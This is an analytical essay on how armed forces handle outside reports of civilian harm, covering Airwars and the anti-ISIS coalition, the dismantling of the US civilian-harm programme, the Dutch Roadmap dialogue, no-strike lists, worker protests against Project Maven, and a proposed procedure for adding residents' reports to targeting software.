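In March 2016, 18 months into the US-led air campaign against Islamic State, Airwars estimated that coalition strikes had killed more than 1,000 civilians, fifty times as many as the coalition had admitted. The admitted total now stands at 1,437 deaths in 342 incidents, according to Airwars' *US-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria*. Much of the increase came from cases reported by sources outside the military. A Pentagon review cited in Airwars' *US Military assessments of civilian harm* (2019) found that reports from these sources accounted for 58% of the dead and wounded the coalition had accepted.

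When a claim arrived, a coalition team looked for a strike near the reported place and date. The first stage was a form with yes-or-no questions, and a single "no" closed the case as "non-credible". A few claims went on to a longer assessment. According to a New York Times investigation that Airwars cites, the team searched only within 50 metres of the reported location, although the safe distance from a 500-pound bomb is 584 metres under a US military standard. Airwars knew of only one on-the-ground investigation during the war.

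Centcom explained that "non-credible" often meant a lack of evidence and did not deny that civilians might have died. The label was very common. Air Force Times (2018) reported that the coalition completed 104 assessments in September 2018 and accepted none of the claims. Responsible Statecraft (2022) reported that the coalition accepted ten claims in a batch of 68 assessments released in March 2022.

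Airwars later examined how the coalition had used the answers Airwars gave to its requests for more detail. Airwars reports that it could match 70 of these answers to declassified files, and that the coalition had accepted only three of the claims (*In many cases, our attempts to help US track civilian deaths went nowhere*, Responsible Statecraft, 2022). The coalition presumably asked about the cases it found hardest to trace, so this sample probably understates the general acceptance rate. But some of the rejections are difficult to defend. In at least 18 cases, the coalition had closed the file before Airwars replied and apparently never reopened it. In another, the coalition asked which of three Mosul neighbourhoods a claim referred to. Airwars sent the time and coordinates of a strike in Ma'moon, but the coalition closed the case because it had not bombed Mushayrifa, a different neighbourhood.

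The coalition also relied on evidence that was likely to miss civilian deaths. In one declassified file, Centcom (2022) closed a claim partly because planners had found no civilians in the building before the strike, which was the point in dispute. Aerial video is also weak evidence because it cannot show people under a collapsed roof. An internal US review found that aerial video had missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where investigators on the ground later found them, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm*.

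Outside reports may also have saved lives during the war. Airwars says that extensive reporting of civilian deaths in west Mosul in March 2017 led the coalition to cut the munitions it released by 30%, and that locally reported casualties fell about as sharply. The coalition may have had other reasons to release fewer munitions. One of its strikes that month had killed at least 105 civilians, which would have worried commanders even without outside reports.

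The coalition's files do not show whether AI contributed to these deaths, because assessors did not examine how targets had been selected. The exchange with Airwars continued after Trump succeeded Obama in 2017, and most of the admissions came afterwards. The exchange became harder in December 2018, when the coalition stopped publishing the dates and locations of its strikes.

### The American plan of 2022 and its dismantling

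In late 2021, reporters and rights groups pressured the Pentagon over the Kabul drone strike and over its failure to investigate earlier strikes properly. One of these, near Baghuz in Syria in 2019, may have killed as many as 70 civilians, according to Just Security's *Amid Civilian Harm Revelations, Defense Bill Takes Measured Steps on Oversight*. In January 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan, which the Pentagon published that August as the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It has 11 objectives and 133 actions.

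The plan put specialists into the regional commands. Fadel and Bowman (2026) report in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* that these specialists watched who came and went from a building, mapped the civilian surroundings and asked whether a smaller bomb would do. Some worked as "red teams" that challenged the assumptions behind a strike. A former official told the Daily Herald that they advised commanders but had no part in the decision.

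The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's watchdog, points out that US law already required the Pentagon to engage regularly with NGOs and to give the public a way to submit allegations. According to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), NGOs and the Red Cross also helped teach a day on outside sources of data in the programme's basic course, which 212 officials took. The report adds that the Center, the programme's central office, put Centcom in touch with NGOs when Centcom held its first interview under the new rules with someone harmed by US forces.

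AI was part of this channel. The center built a layer for Maven that shows the civilian environment on the same map as the targets, and a prototype assistant that answers staff questions about that environment. In one Army exercise, the assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97%. The Department of War does not give an error rate, so the time saved could come from either better software or less checking.

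The programme had problems before it was cut. The Inspector General judged that by February 2025, two and a half years after launch, seven of the 11 objectives were mostly complete and none was fully complete. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024.

Pete Hegseth, who became defence secretary in January 2025, asked the military's top commanders whether they preferred to cut the civilian-protection programme's staff by 65%, keep only a small office in Washington, or end the programme. Nine chose the 65% cut and two rejected all three options, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Centcom warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification" if it lost its team. Hegseth cut the programme much further than any commander had proposed.

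Sources disagree about the size of the staff cuts, probably because they counted different posts. The Los Angeles Times reports that staff across a number of teams were cut by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Defense One reports that staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Centcom's team went from ten people to one according to its commander, and from 16 to one according to Defense One. The center shrank from about 40 people to nine. Nobody on Centcom's team reviewed the school in Minab, although it is uncertain whether they would have caught the error.

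The cuts also affected the channels outside groups use to report civilian harm. The Army stopped funding a shared database of civilian harm that was due to start in October 2025. After the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send Southern Command its records of civilian casualties and learned that the command had no way to receive them. The Pentagon told Airwars to send them to the center, which by then had nine staff, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Other commands still accept reports. Two of the six reports of civilian harm that AFRICOM acted on in 2025 came from civil society organisations through its public portal, and Centcom was assessing 15 incidents in Yemen that NGOs had reported, according to the Department of Defense.

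Most of the staff lost their posts under the new government, but the laws remained in force. The Inspector General warned that the Pentagon might not be complying with them. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress some of the disruption came from reorganisation rather than an attempt to scrap the programme. A proposal from April 2026 would restore about 70 posts, but Hegseth had not signed it by the end of August. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that in September the United States stayed away from a meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian-protection group it had helped to found.

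A legal duty to listen to NGOs evidently has little effect without people to read what the NGOs send. The commanders' objections are still encouraging for outside groups, because they suggest that many officers found the work useful and did not see it as a concession to critics.

### The Dutch dialogue

In June 2015 a Dutch air strike on an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, killed at least 85 civilians. The Dutch government took more than four years to acknowledge it. In May 2020 six organisations, including Airwars, the peace group PAX and a research programme at Utrecht University, proposed regular talks with the defence ministry, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict, one of the six.

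The first round of these talks, known as the Roadmap Process, produced ten recommendations. The Nuhanovic Foundation writes that many of them later appeared in the minister's plans for new policy. The ministry set up a team for the protection of civilians and began telling parliament about the risks to civilians in some new missions. A second round ended in 2024 with 16 more recommendations, which Airwars (2024) published. These include a channel for civilians to report harm and a central database in which every incident has its own reference number.

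Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of the talks. Two of the main accounts come from participants. One is *Policy Recommendations to Meaningfully Mitigate Civilian Harm in Military Operations* (Karlshøj-Pedersen and Dorsey, 2024). Megan Karlshøj-Pedersen works for Airwars, and Jessica Dorsey sits on its board (Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights, 2025). Participants know the talks well but have an incentive to see them as worthwhile.

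The ministry's next case is a better test. In March 2016 a Dutch aircraft bombed a building at the University of Mosul on the basis of American intelligence that was seven weeks old. Islamic State had apparently left, and two families were moving out to escape the bombing. Airwars raised the case with the US military in 2017, but Centcom called it "non-credible", so the coalition never told the Dutch. After Dutch journalists reported the deaths in 2023, the ministry sent investigators to the site and interviewed witnesses. In March 2026 it admitted killing seven civilians, apologised and offered compensation. Just Security reports that Centcom still calls the claim non-credible.

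The two governments judged the same strike differently. Journalists prompted the Dutch investigation, and the dialogue probably made it more thorough. The ministry still doesn't routinely search local media for reports of deaths after its own strikes, and it still depends on American intelligence.

AI was not part of the dialogue or the 16 recommendations. The Mosul case is still relevant to targeting software because the seven-week delay was within the coalition's limit, and software could automatically enforce a shorter limit if an army set one. Unlike the American programme, the Dutch changes have outlasted several ministers. Ank Bijleveld ordered the original review in 2019, Kajsa Ollongren announced the new policy in 2022, Ruben Brekelmans later apologised in person in Hawija, and Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius accepted responsibility for Mosul.

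### Protected sites and notification

Aid agencies try to prevent attacks by telling armies in advance where their hospitals, offices and convoys are. An agency sends the coordinates of each site, usually with a description of the building, to the armed forces directly or through the UN. Military staff confirm receipt and add the site to a no-strike list. Planners then check proposed targets against the list. The crew that fires also needs the list, because the crew may change targets in flight. For a convoy, the agency also sends the route and times, which have to reach every unit along the road.

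The law protects a hospital whether or not anyone has registered it. Registration is meant to prevent mistakes, but it can fail at several points. Médecins Sans Frontières had sent American forces the coordinates of its hospital in Kunduz days before the attack of 3 October 2015, which killed 42 people, and the hospital was on the no-strike list. According to the US military's investigation, the gunship took off early, without the list loaded, and part of its communications equipment failed in flight. The crew was looking for another building and settled on the hospital because it seemed to fit the description. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the coordinates to a headquarters that did have the list, but nobody there noticed the match.

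No account of Kunduz mentions targeting AI, but ordinary software could have compared the two sets of coordinates in less than a second. This check is one of the clearest cases for automation in targeting, because it requires no judgement about who is a fighter and a false alarm would have caused only a short delay.

Software would help less where the information never reaches the people who fire, or where they disregard it. In April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven workers from the aid group World Central Kitchen, which had coordinated its convoy's route with the Israeli military. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* points out that Israeli forces have also killed clearly marked medics and journalists, and that some reports describe these attacks as deliberate, in which case a more accurate list would not have saved the victims.

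No-strike lists are part of ordinary targeting procedure, so they are harder for a new government to abolish than a separate programme. The lists can still go out of date if the government dismisses the people who keep track of schools and clinics.

### Workers who refuse to build the software

Companies need engineers' labour, which gives engineers a form of influence that residents lack. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

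The protest changed Google's conduct but did not stop Maven. Palantir took over, and the number of users kept growing. Google's withdrawal may have delayed the project, but no public evidence shows by how much. The change at Google was also temporary. The company dropped its promise on weapons in February 2025, weeks after Trump returned to office.

Later protests had mixed results. In 2024 Google fired about 50 workers after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some cloud and AI services to a unit of the Israeli military. Its employees had protested for months, but the immediate cause was a Guardian report that the military was using Microsoft's cloud to store Palestinians' phone calls. Workers may have more success when they object to one documented use than when they ask a company to give up all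 military work.

By 2026 a company, Anthropic, was itself in dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to remove safeguards that prevent the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", though reports suggested that US forces were still using Claude widely in the bombing of Iran, according to Airwars. Neither safeguard would rule out software that recommends targets to an officer, so a supplier could win such a dispute without changing how the military uses Maven.

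Engineers' refusal to build military software has the most effect when nobody else can do the work. Armies can usually find another supplier, so engineers may achieve more by agreeing to build the software only with particular safeguards, such as a log of what it recommended.

### A procedure for using residents' reports

Residents could help correct a targeting database without learning what the targets are. Suppose an army's records list a building as a barracks, but a clinic moved in two years ago. A nurse tells a local health association, which records the building's location, its current use and the date of the information. The association gives the position to within ten metres, because Airwars found that a 100-metre grid square is too coarse in a town, where it contains several buildings.

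The association keeps the nurse's name and sends the army only the facts about the building, along with several hundred other entries. Where possible, it supports the entry with a public source, such as a health ministry register, so that nobody needs to ask who reported it. It accepts no information about individuals. The agreement would also have to forbid the army from using the entries to find people, though outsiders could not easily verify that it complied.

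Civilian-harm specialists outside the targeting team then check the entry. AI could translate it, remove duplicates and compare old and new satellite images, but a person should decide what to enter. American rules for assessing claims after a strike already require staff to consider whether a report may be disinformation, and the same test would suit these entries.

The army should check a report even when it doesn't trust it, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 1% of buildings with an old military label are now in civilian use. The association reports 60% of these, and also wrongly reports 1% of the buildings that are still military. A report then raises the probability that a building is civilian from 1% to 38%. Suppose also that images show signs of civilian use at 80% of the converted buildings and 2% of the military ones. If images of the reported building show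 such signs, the probability rises to 96%, provided errors in the reports and the images are unrelated.

An enemy could weaken the system by registering its own buildings as clinics. If it registered 20% of them, a report alone would raise the probability that a building is a clinic to only about 3%, and a report with matching images would raise it to 55%. The army would then need better evidence, such as a recent visit by an aid agency. It would still have no good reason to discard the reports, because a 55% chance of bombing a clinic is far too high.

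Once the specialists accept the entry, it has to appear in the targeting software, which the American analyst's note about the school in Minab did not. Maven's civilian layer could display the entry, but a symbol on a map is easy to overlook. The software should attach a warning to the barracks record and to any target close enough that the planned weapon could damage the clinic. It should block approval until a named officer has explained in writing why the attack may go ahead. Entries would need a review date, since a clinic can move out again.

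The procedure could fail if commanders can clear hundreds of warnings at once. They apparently bypassed the warnings in the Iranian records. The procedure could also make unregistered places less safe if planners start to treat a blank on the map as proof that no civilians are there. Poor districts and areas under an armed group's control would probably have the most blanks. The association could measure part of this problem by withholding a random sample of 100 known clinics and schools and asking the army how many its own records had already identified. It would hand over the sample immediately afterwards.

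A new government might dismiss the specialists and leave the reports unread. The army should therefore return a dated receipt with a reference number for every entry, and the association should keep a copy outside the country. If a missile later hit the clinic, the receipt would prove that the army had been told, even if the office that issued it no longer existed.
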